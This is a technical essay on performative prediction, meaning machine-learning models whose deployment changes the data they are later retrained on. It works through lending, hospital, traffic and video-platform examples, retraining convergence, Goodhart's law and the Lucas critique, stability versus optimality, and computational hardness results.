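# Machine learning when the world responds to the deployed model: can a learner still serve its principal?

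## What changes when the data respond to the deployed model?

Machine learning fits a rule to past data and applies it to new cases. The standard theory assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and that using the rule doesn't change that source. This is reasonable for a program that reads handwritten digits, but it fails when the rule guides decisions about people or firms, because they react and their reactions affect the next batch of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into the theory of supervised learning, where an algorithm learns from examples to predict an outcome. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" is performative because saying it is the act of apologizing.

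A similar difficulty arises whenever a person or firm acts through an algorithm that keeps learning while customers, rivals and other algorithms adjust to it.

### A lender whose forecasts affect default

Perdomo and colleagues' first example is a bank that estimates each applicant's risk of default and charges riskier applicants more interest. Higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so a high estimate makes default more likely. The bank is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests the deployed system should serve. The *learner* is the algorithm that updates the default model from repayment records. The *deployed policy* is the rule in use at a given time, here the model and the price list that turns a risk estimate into an interest rate. The repayment records are *endogenous data*, meaning that their distribution depends on the policy in use when the bank collected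 them. A recession also changes repayment records, but that change is exogenous because it would have happened under any model.

Economists had described the lender's problem decades earlier. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, argued that a bank's interest rate affects the riskiness of its loans in two ways. The rate changes who borrows, since a high rate matters less to people who doubt they will repay. It also changes what borrowers do, since a higher rate pushes firms towards projects that succeed less often but earn more when they succeed.

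The first channel alone can make a higher price less profitable. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a project that turns a loan of 100 into 120 for certain, and the other half have one that yields 150 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Both projects return 120 on average, and the bank cannot tell them apart. At 20 per cent interest, everyone is willing to borrow. The bank gets back 120 from each safe borrower and 96 on average from each risky one, a return of 8 per cent. At 21 per cent, the safe borrowers leave, and the bank gets back 96.8 on average from those who stay, a loss of 3.2 per cent. The default rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, and nothing in the records from the earlier period predicts the increase.

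Actual effects can be much smaller. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) analysed a nationwide randomised trial of a credit card that accounted for 15 per cent of all first-time formal loans in Mexico. The sample was 144,000 clients new to banking, between 2007 and 2009, according to J-PAL's *Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards*. Over 26 months, 19 per cent defaulted, and an interest rate 30 percentage points lower reduced default by 2.5 points, or about an eighth.

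If borrowers on high interest rates default more often, a lender would struggle to tell from its ordinary records whether the high rate attracted riskier borrowers or made the same people more likely to default. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separates these effects with an experiment that randomised the rates in 58,000 offers mailed to former clients of a South African lender. Each letter advertised one rate, and borrowers learned their actual contract rate only after accepting. Among borrowers with the same contract rate, differences in default between those who accepted different advertised rates therefore reflect who each rate attracted. The effect of the terms themselves can be measured by comparing borrowers who accepted the same advertised rate but received different contract rates.

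Applicants can also change the features that the model uses. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that customers may alter their payment patterns once they know that a model scores them, and the correlations in the historical data then no longer hold. They consider this the harder problem. A bank could in principle handle the effect of its prices by predicting default at each interest rate, but that does not address applicants who change their features.

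The lender's own decisions also determine which data it has. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes that a lender using a model to approve loans has records only of the loans it approved. The data that train the new model therefore leave out everyone the old one turned away.

### Where the ordinary argument breaks

Write z for one record, consisting of an applicant's features x and the outcome y, and θ for the parameters of a model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that record. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is a common choice. Ordinary risk minimisation supposes a fixed distribution D and looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss:

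Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is a random draw from D.

Nobody knows D, so the learner works from a sample. A model's average loss on the sample approximates its expected loss on D. With enough records and limits on how complicated the candidate models may be, the approximation is good for all of them at once. The learner can therefore compare models that nobody has ever used, pick the best, and expect it to do about as well on future cases as on the sample.

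Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a *distribution map*, a function that assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that arises once θ is in use. The quantity of interest becomes the *performative risk*, the expected loss of a model on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is a random draw from D(θ).

Now θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. Suppose the bank collected its records while an older model φ was in use. The average loss of a new candidate θ on those records estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)). The bank needs Risk(θ, D(θ)). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the second into the first plus a remainder:

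PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The ordinary argument fails when it compares untried models, because it treats the bracketed expression as zero. More records do not fix this. They improve the estimate of the first term but, in general, carry no information about how any other model would perform after its own deployment.

The Mexican estimate allows a rough worked example. Suppose all applicants look alike, so that the model is a single number, the forecast probability of default. The old forecast was 11 per cent, but 19 per cent of borrowers defaulted. Suppose too that the bank adds 3 points of interest for every extra point of forecast risk, and that default rises in proportion to interest, at the trial's ratio of 2.5 points for every 30. On the existing records, the old model has an expected squared error of 0.1603, and a new model that forecasts 19 per cent has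 0.1539. The bank adopts the new model. Interest rises by 24 points, default rises to 21 per cent, and the new model's expected squared error rises to 0.1663, higher than the old model's 0.1603 on the existing records. The new forecast is now two points too low, but most of the increase in its error arises because the new policy moved the default rate closer to 50 per cent, where outcomes are harder to predict.

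The distribution map is a simplification because it assumes that only the model changes the data, and that the same model always produces the same distribution. These assumptions fit badly when a population remembers last year's policy or the economy is in recession.

### Three kinds of counterpart

Applicants are the simplest case. They respond to the bank's rule by borrowing or going elsewhere, and they may tidy up their accounts. A distribution map describes the result fairly well.

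A rival bank with its own learning algorithm is harder to represent in the map. When the first bank changes its prices, the rival's algorithm adjusts to the new flow of customers, the first bank's algorithm adjusts to that, and so on. The data the first bank sees after deploying a model depend on what the rival's algorithm has learned so far, so the same model can lead to different data in March and in June.

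Then suppose many applicants arrive through a comparison website whose algorithm ranks lenders to maximise the website's own commission. That algorithm is also a learner, but it doesn't act for the bank, and the bank can't retrain it or give it a new objective. The bank can only offer a *transfer*, a payment that depends on what the other party does or on what results.

### Regret, equilibrium and commitment

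When counterparts adjust, the vocabulary of game theory becomes useful, and one small game is enough to introduce it. A lender either trusts applicants' stated incomes or checks them, and applicants either report honestly or inflate. Checking lowers the lender's payoff by 1 and recovers nothing, though it hurts applicants who inflated. Honest reports are worth 2 more to the lender than inflated ones. In each cell below, the lender's payoff comes first.

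| | Applicants report honestly | Applicants inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Lender trusts | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Lender checks | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. Applicants' best response is to inflate if the lender trusts, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and to be honest if the lender checks.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Trusting saves the lender the cost of a check whatever applicants do. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the lender trusts, applicants inflate, and the lender earns 1.

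*Stackelberg commitment* means that one player binds itself to a strategy first, and the other responds knowing it. A lender that commits to checking every file gets honest reports and earns 2. If it instead commits to checking slightly more than half of the files at random, honest reporting is still the better choice, and the lender earns nearly 2.5. The most it can secure by committing first, its *Stackelberg value*, is 2.5.

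*Regret* is what the best single fixed action would have earned on the same observed sequence, minus what the learner earned. Suppose the lender checks for ten rounds, applicants report honestly throughout, and the lender earns 20. Trusting them in all ten rounds would have earned 30, so the lender's regret is 10.

Yet applicants were honest because the lender checked. Had it trusted from the start, and had the applicants responded as the table implies, it would have earned 10. Regret misleads because it holds the other side's behaviour fixed, just as ordinary risk misleads because it holds D fixed. *Policy regret* instead compares what the lender earned with what a fixed action would have earned once the others had responded to it. On that measure, neither always trusting nor always checking beats what the lender did. A learner that only reduces ordinary regret may drift towards trusting,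 and it can settle at a payoff of 1 per round with no ordinary regret.

The same vocabulary applies to prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat the *performatively optimal* model, the one with the lowest performative risk, as the choice of a Stackelberg leader to whom the population responds. A *performatively stable* model fits the data its own deployment produces at least as well as any other model does, and neither optimality nor stability implies the other.

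### Goodhart, Lucas and the congested road

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, some forecast will still come true after publication. In the lending case above, that forecast is a default rate of about 21.7 per cent.

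Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks targeted the measures of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily, and those relationships then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without naming its origin, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. The account adds that the breakdown was most severe for the measures chosen as targets.

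In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the practice of estimating an economy's behaviour from past data and then using the estimates to simulate new policies. The estimated relationships reflect people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation stays constant, the data show a stable link between inflation and output. If a government permanently raises average inflation to exploit the link, expected inflation rises by the same amount and output returns to its earlier level.

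Lucas also wrote down something close to a distribution map, θ(λ), which gives the parameters of behaviour as a function of the policy parameters λ. (His θ describes the public, whereas the θ of performative prediction describes the deployed model.) He also saw the point about retraining. Forecasters of the time regularly refitted their equations and shifted the intercepts when recent errors were all in the same direction. Lucas granted that this produced good short-term forecasts but denied that the forecasts were any evidence about what a different policy would do.

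These ideas apply even when nobody is gaming the measure. People now often reduce them to the slogan that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target, which wrongly suggests that somebody must be. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that recommends a side road as the fastest way out after a concert. Suppose the side road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every hundred cars, while the main road takes 30. If two thousand drivers follow the advice, the side road takes 40. The drivers haven't faked anything or tried to influence the app. They wanted to get home, and the forecast was wrong because they believed it. Lucas's firms aren't cheating either when they revise what they expect.

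### Low loss and the principal's aims

When data respond to predictions, a learner can achieve a low loss and still fail to give the principal what it wanted, or give the principal what it wanted despite a high loss.

Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts which patients will soon need readmission. Staff follow up with those at high risk, and some stay well as a result, so the forecasts for them turn out wrong, as the hospital hoped. In the second, a model predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the forecast, which is then recorded as correct. An evaluation based on accuracy alone would therefore favor the second model.

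The lender's case is less stark. In the worked example, the new model predicted worse than the old one, and a bank that judged it by squared error would withdraw it. But under the new model the bank charged 24 points more interest, which the 79 per cent of borrowers who did not default paid, while the default rate was two points higher. If borrowers did not leave for a rival, the bank probably made more money with the new model.

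A principal who only wants accurate predictions can still impose costs on other people. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who publishes a scoring formula, knowing what it costs people to manipulate each input. The statistician can correct the formula in advance so that it predicts as well as if everyone had been honest. People still pay to manipulate their data, because anyone who abstained would score worse than the rest, but they end up gaining nothing from it. This cost is an *externality*, an effect on others for which the statistician pays nothing. A planner who counted it would shrink the formula's coefficients further than the statistician does and accept slightly worse predictions.

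## Does repeated retraining settle down?

A firm whose model has changed its own data usually fits a new model to the new data, deploys it, and does the same again some months later. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this habit, *repeated risk minimisation*, in which the learner has so many records that it knows the current distribution exactly. If θ is the model in use, the next model is

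G(θ) = the φ that minimises Risk(φ, D(θ)).

In this notation, a model θ is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, so the updates stop once the firm deploys it. The firm reaches such a model only if one exists and the sequence θ, G(θ), G(G(θ)) and so on approaches it.

The simplest example is a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model forecasts 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared error. For the lender, X = +1 could stand for a poor payment record and Y = 1 for default. The number μ measures the part of the link between record and default that doesn't depend on the model, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

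The best forecast is the true probability, so retraining turns θ into θ′ = μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a bank that starts at θ = 0 gets 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and tends to 0.25. There the model forecasts default for 75 per cent of the applicants with poor records, and 75 per cent of them default. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance. (The stable value is not the one with the lowest performative risk.)

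### Why weak feedback dies out

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three assumptions:

- *ε-sensitivity*: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. The distance is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- *γ-strong convexity*: as a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖².
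- *β-smoothness*: the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β times any change in θ or in the record z.

To see how they combine, take two models θ and θ′ a distance r apart. Sensitivity means that the data they produce are at most εr apart. By smoothness, a shift of that size in the data changes the expected slope of the loss, at any given model, by at most βεr. At G(θ′) the slope is zero on the data from θ′, because G(θ′) is the best fit to them, so on the data from θ it is at most βεr. But strong convexity makes the slope on the data from θ grow by at least γ for every unit of distance from their own best fit, G(θ). Hence

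‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

The full proof also covers a best fit at the edge of the permitted range, where the slope need not be zero. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most that ratio. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, the shift in the data can make the next change to the model as large as the last one, or larger, so the distances need not shrink.

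For the coin, β = γ = 2, so the ratio equals ε, and the bound of 0.2 is the rate at which the bank's sequence converged. To cut the distance to a hundredth of its initial value, retraining needs at most 3 rounds at a ratio of 0.2, 7 at 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. The last two bounds are of little use to a bank that must wait a year for each round's defaults.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped, and Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each. The most surprising is the one without strong convexity. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y always equal εθ. The stable model is θ = 0. But each round of retraining treats y as fixed, so the loss is linear in θ and has its minimum at one end of the range. From any start other than 0, retraining therefore jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

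### Strong feedback and penalties

A learner cannot choose how people react, but it can add curvature to its loss by penalising large forecasts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

Hardt's example is a video platform that forecasts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high forecasts. Suppose people watch a certain video for 10 minutes plus 1.5 times the forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0, ordinary retraining gives 10, 25 and then 47.5 minutes, and the forecasts grow without limit. If training adds a penalty of δ times the squared forecast, the next forecast is (10 + 1.5f)/(1 + δ), where f is the current one. At δ = 2, the forecasts are 0, 3.3, 5 and 5.8, and they approach 6.7.

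The forecasts settle, but they are wrong. When the forecast is 6.7 minutes, people watch for 20. The limit is also not performatively stable for the original squared error, since the only forecast that would reproduce itself is −20 minutes. Hardt argues that the videos are still ranked correctly, which may be enough for a platform but not for a bank that sets interest rates. But the ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for all videos. By Hardt's formula, a video that people would watch for 8 minutes plus twice the forecast settles at 8, ahead of the better video at 6.7.

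However, two early retrainings are enough to measure the feedback strength, as long as the response is linear and does not change over time. The unpenalised forecasts rose by 10 and then by 15, and the ratio of the second step to the first gives a feedback strength of 1.5.

The same arithmetic applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's text comes from a fixed human source and the rest from the latest model, the distance from the human source shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all old text in one pool and add new text in the same proportions, the distance falls roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Hardt assumes that each model exactly reproduces the distribution of its training text, which ignores the rare phrases that a finite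 sample misses.

### Cutoffs and endless alternation

Repeated retraining can fail to converge if the data change abruptly when the model changes slightly. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a model that consists of one forecast θ between 0 and 1, judged by squared error. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 if θ is below 1/2. A learner that starts at 1 observes only zeros and retrains to 0. It then observes only ones and retrains to 1. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each is as wrong as possible. No stable model exists, because the best fit to either outcome produces the other.

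Such jumps arise when people act on a forecast only if it crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. It cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Doctors who treat every patient above a given risk create the same kind of jump.

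The whole distribution can change smoothly even if each student's outcome jumps at the cutoff. If scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, so the overall graduation rate changes without a jump, though perhaps steeply. If many students share the same score, they all cross together and the rate jumps.

### The difficulty of finding one stable model

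When the data respond continuously to the model, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, and the loss is convex, a stable model exists even if εβ/γ is far above 1. Retraining may fail to reach it. Another algorithm might succeed, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete even when the ratio is only slightly above 1.

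PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. An example is a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street in and one street out. A route starts at a junction with a street out and none in. Since the network is finite and the route can never rejoin itself, it must end somewhere, and the problem is to find an end. A short description can define a network with a huge number of junctions, so following the route may take far too long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is also PPAD-complete.

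The proof turns hard fixed-point problems into retraining problems. Let the data consist of a single point g(θ), and let the loss be half the squared distance between θ and that point. Retraining then replaces θ with g(θ). Now take a map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ small. The fixed points of g are those of T, but g changes only slightly faster than θ, so the ratio is barely above 1. However, when λ is small, a model must be very nearly stable to be an approximate fixed point of T.

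The ratio at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on how much instability the learner will tolerate. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases already occur at ratios of up to about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues find a fast algorithm only for a much narrower band above 1, whose width shrinks with the fourth power of the tolerance. The problem can be hard even when the response is linear, if each parameter must stay within an interval. Without those limits, finding the stable model would usually mean solving a system of linear equations.

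They also prove a result that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about computation. If an algorithm can learn about the population only by proposing a model and finding out what retraining would return, the number of proposals it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A bank would have to deploy a model for each proposal.

### Randomising over models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by allowing the learner to use several models. For each person, the learner draws one model at random from a list, and the person responds to the model drawn. Such a mixture is *stable* if no single model would have a lower expected loss on the data the mixture produces. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret per round tends to zero on every possible sequence of losses. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm finds a stable mixture, whatever the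 distribution map.

To prove this, suppose that in round t the algorithm deploys θₜ, receives a record zₜ drawn from D(θₜ), and incurs the loss ℓ(zₜ; θₜ). No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who picks each loss after seeing the algorithm's choice, so they also hold when the population's response determines the loss. After T rounds, the algorithm's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same records by at most its regret divided by T. A model's loss on a single record can differ from its expected loss under D(θₜ), but given the past these differences average zero, so the same bound holds in expectation for the distributions D(θₜ). Deploying one of the T models at random, each with equal probability, produces the average of those distributions, so the equal mixture of the models is stable to within regret divided by T.

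Familiar algorithms qualify, including gradient descent, which moves the parameters a little way down the slope after each record. If the loss is convex, gradient descent shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√T. If the loss is strongly convex, the gap falls roughly as (log T)/T, both for gradient descent and for a learner that refits its model each round to all past records. If the slope of the loss never exceeds 1 and no two models are more than 1 apart, the bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 after 22,500 rounds for a convex loss, and after about 340 for a strongly convex one with γ = 1.

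However, every round requires a new deployment, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ the permitted gap. Each time their algorithm deploys a model, it estimates the slope of the loss from a batch of records and uses it to discard part of the range of candidates. When little of the range remains, it computes the weights of the mixture from the stored slopes, without further deployments. No algorithm can do much better at high accuracy, but a model with millions of parameters would still need too many deployments to be practical.

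If εβ/γ is at most 1, the firm does not have to randomise, because the average of the parameters in this mixture is a stable model. The loss must still be convex in the parameters, whatever the ratio. For example, suppose the outcome z always equals the deployed parameter, which lies between 0 and 1, and a model θ has loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as θ moves away from z. On the outcomes that any mixture produces, either model 0 or model 1 then has an average loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's. The guarantees therefore do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

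The alternating example shows that stability guarantees little. Suppose the learner refits to all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones. Its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2. The outcome is 0 when the forecast is exactly 1/2 and 1 when it is slightly lower, so in the long run half the outcomes are ones and the squared error tends to 1/4. No fixed forecast fits such data better, so the mixture of these forecasts is stable in the limit.

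This error of 1/4 is lower than the error of 1 that alternation produced, but someone who knew nothing and always predicted 1/2 would also have an error of 1/4. In this example no model has a lower performative risk, so the learner could not have done better. Stability alone does not establish that, because it compares models on data that the mixture has already caused. Ordinary regret has the same limitation in the game between the lender and its applicants.

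### Populations with a memory

A distribution map assumes that people have finished reacting before the learner collects its data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new forecast, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a scoring model works. They describe a framework by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution. In this framework, a model and a distribution are stable together if the distribution stays the same while the firm keeps using the model, and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

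Repeated retraining can still converge when the population adjusts slowly. Suppose that in the coin example only half of the population reacts to the new model each round, while the data for the other half stay as they were. A bank that starts at θ = 0.2 and retrains every round gets 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239, and again approaches 0.25. Each round now removes two fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25, instead of four fifths.

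The no-regret argument also holds when the data depend on the past in any way, and when several learners shift one another's data. Farina and Perdomo show that the models a no-regret algorithm deploys have, on average, almost as low a loss as the best fixed model on the same data. When the data depend on the past, this guarantee covers only the sequence of models actually deployed. The firm cannot stop learning, draw from its old models at random and rely on the same guarantee, since those models might produce different data in a different order.

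### Policies that act over many steps

In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm learns a policy for choosing a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. For example, a recommendation policy may change what its users want. Earlier work found that repeated optimisation with a penalty converges if the environment responds weakly enough to the policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether mixtures also remove that condition in reinforcement learning, and finds that this depends on the type of stability.

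A mixture is *globally stable* if no other policy would get more reward in the environments that the mixture brings about. Sometimes not even a mixture can be globally stable. *Local stability* requires only that no small step towards another policy would raise reward, to a first approximation. Mandal's algorithm achieves local stability in any environment, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In each situation, it raises the probability of actions with high estimated value, and it does so faster in situations that the current policy reaches often.

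Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages that the policy must survive to earn anything. At each stage one action is safe and the other fails with a fixed probability, say 0.2. The safe action is the same at every stage, and the environment makes it whichever action the deployed policy favours less. Suppose there are ten stages and the learner mixes two policies that both choose almost evenly, one leaning slightly towards the first action and the other towards the second. Each action is then safe half of the time, and the mixture survives all ten stages with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Switching to the first action at a single stage gains nothing, because the average survival rate at that stage is still 0.9. Switching to it at all ten stages raises the average survival rate to about 55 per cent, because the policy then always survives in one environment and survives with probability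 0.8¹⁰, about 11 per cent, in the other. The mixture is therefore nearly stable locally but far from stable globally, and Mandal proves that every other mixture also has a global gap bounded away from zero.

A principal should not conclude that it ought to switch to the policy that always chooses the first action, because once that policy was deployed, the environment would make the second action safe and the policy would survive only 11 per cent of the time.

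Global stability becomes approximately attainable if the policy can shift the environment's transition probabilities only within a narrow range, but the guarantee is weak over long horizons. Suppose that the probabilities stay within 0.01 of a fixed reference, measured by the sum of absolute differences, and that each later reward counts for 0.9 of the one before. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's total reward can exceed 10, yet Mandal's bound still allows a gap of 9 after unlimited training. The corresponding impossibility result gives a gap of only about 0.011. That theorem applies only to learners with limited experience, at most about 8,300 trial runs when there are 20 actions, although Mandal calls a remaining gap unavoidable.

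## Is a stable model a good one, and can the best one be found?

A firm that has reached a performatively stable model has no reason to retrain, but the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk, might serve it better. A stable model is like a Nash equilibrium because the model is a best response to the data and the data are the population's response to the model. The optimal model is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose. The leader could also choose the stable model, so the optimal model's risk is never higher.

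### The best forecast in the coin example

In the coin example, the bank's model puts the strength of the link between payment record and default at θ, while the true strength is q = μ + εθ. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between forecast and truth:

PR(θ) = (1/4 − q²) + (θ − q)² = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

For ε below 1/2, the risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), whereas the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model is θ = 0.25, with a risk of 0.1875, and the optimum is θ = 1/3, with a risk of about 0.1833.

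At the optimum, the bank forecasts default for 83 per cent of applicants with poor records, but only 77 per cent of them default. The exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the squared error. But it also moves default rates further from 50 per cent, which makes outcomes easier to predict and cuts the variance from 0.1875 to 0.1789. (Whether a bank should gain accuracy by causing defaults is a separate question.)

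If the bank retrained on the data that the optimal model produces, it would get θ = 0.267, and further rounds would lead back to 0.25. To stay at the optimum, the bank must therefore keep a model that its own records show to be biased. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. For the same reason, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, stability is much easier to verify than optimality. Checking stability takes one deployment and one refit, while proving optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform after its own deployment.

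### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues show that every optimum lies within a certain distance of every stable model. As in the retraining theorem, they assume the distribution map is ε-sensitive and the loss is γ-strongly convex. They also assume a model's loss changes by at most L times any change in the record.

Take a model at distance d from a stable one. By strong convexity, its loss on the stable model's data is at least (γ/2)d² higher than the stable model's own loss. Deploying it would change the data, but this could lower its loss by at most Lεd. If d is greater than 2Lε/γ, the possible gain is too small to make up the difference. Hence

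‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The bound holds whether or not retraining converges. In the coin example, γ = 2, and L = 1 provided that forecasts stay between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

The corresponding guarantee for the risk can be much weaker. In the coin example, Perdomo and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the stable model's risk exceeds the optimum by at most 0.44. The actual difference is 0.004, and a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone has a total risk of only 0.25.

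With stronger feedback, the stable model can be the worst one available. Let μ = 0 and ε = 0.8, so that payment records are linked to default only through the forecasts. Retraining turns θ into 0.8θ and converges to 0, where the bank forecasts a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone and has a risk of 0.25. The performative risk is now 1/4 − 0.6θ², which is highest at θ = 0. At θ = 1/2, the bank forecasts certain default for applicants with poor records and certain repayment for the rest. Its forecasts are correct for 90 per cent of each group, and its risk is 0.10.

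*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives conditions that rule this out. If ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge, the performative risk is strongly convex, and a learner that follows its slope downhill will reach the optimum. The threshold is sharp, and for the coin it is 1/2. The theorem also requires *mixture dominance*, which means that if two models are averaged, any model's risk on the data the averaged model produces is at most its average risk on the data the two models produce separately. For some simple shifts, in which the model only moves a fixed distribution up or down, the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is.

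### Estimating the response first

To find the optimum, a firm must learn how the data would change under a different model, which retraining does not take into account. If the firm knows the general form of the response, it can estimate the distribution map and use a computer to search for the optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a protocol by Lin and Zrnic in which the firm deploys a range of models, fits a map to all the records, and minimises the estimated performative risk.

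The coin example has two unknowns, μ and ε, so deploying two models is enough to find the optimum. Among applicants with poor records, 70 per cent default under θ = 0 and 74 per cent under θ = 0.2. The default rate rises by 0.04 when θ rises by 0.2, so ε = 0.2, and the formula then gives the optimum, θ = 1/3. A bank that simply retrains has the same data after two rounds, but it converges to θ = 0.25.

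Real samples make this harder. With 10,000 such applicants under each model, the estimate of ε has a standard error of about 0.03. If the estimate is two standard errors too high, the bank deploys θ = 0.42 and does slightly worse than it would with the stable model. Comparing θ = 0 with θ = 0.5 would reduce the standard error to about 0.012, but the bank would have to try a more extreme model on real applicants.

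If the assumed form of the response is wrong, more data will not correct the error. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that Xue and Sun guard against this by considering all maps close to the estimated one and choosing the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

Data from one deployment is sometimes enough to predict the effects of a new model. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study cases in which features stay the same and each person's outcome depends on the forecast for that person. They train a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the recorded forecast. Before deploying a new model, the bank can enter that model's forecasts into the second one to predict the outcomes.

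The difficulty is that an ordinary model gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features, so its records may not separate the effect of the forecast from that of the features. In the coin example, a single deployment reveals only the sum μ + εθ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effects can be separated:

- The bank adds random noise to its forecasts, so that similar applicants receive different ones.
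- The forecasts come in a few grades, while the direct effect of the features is continuous. A jump in default between two grades is then due to the forecast.
- The deployed model is much more complicated than the true link between features and outcomes. The extra variation in its forecasts then plays the part of the noise.

All three require the bank to have stored its forecasts alongside the outcomes.

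### Searching by deployment

A firm can also improve its model step by step. The slope of the performative risk is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, plus the effect of the resulting change in the data. For the coin, these are 2(θ − μ − εθ) and −2εθ. At the stable model the first is zero, which is why retraining stops there. The second is −0.1, so a higher θ would still reduce the risk.

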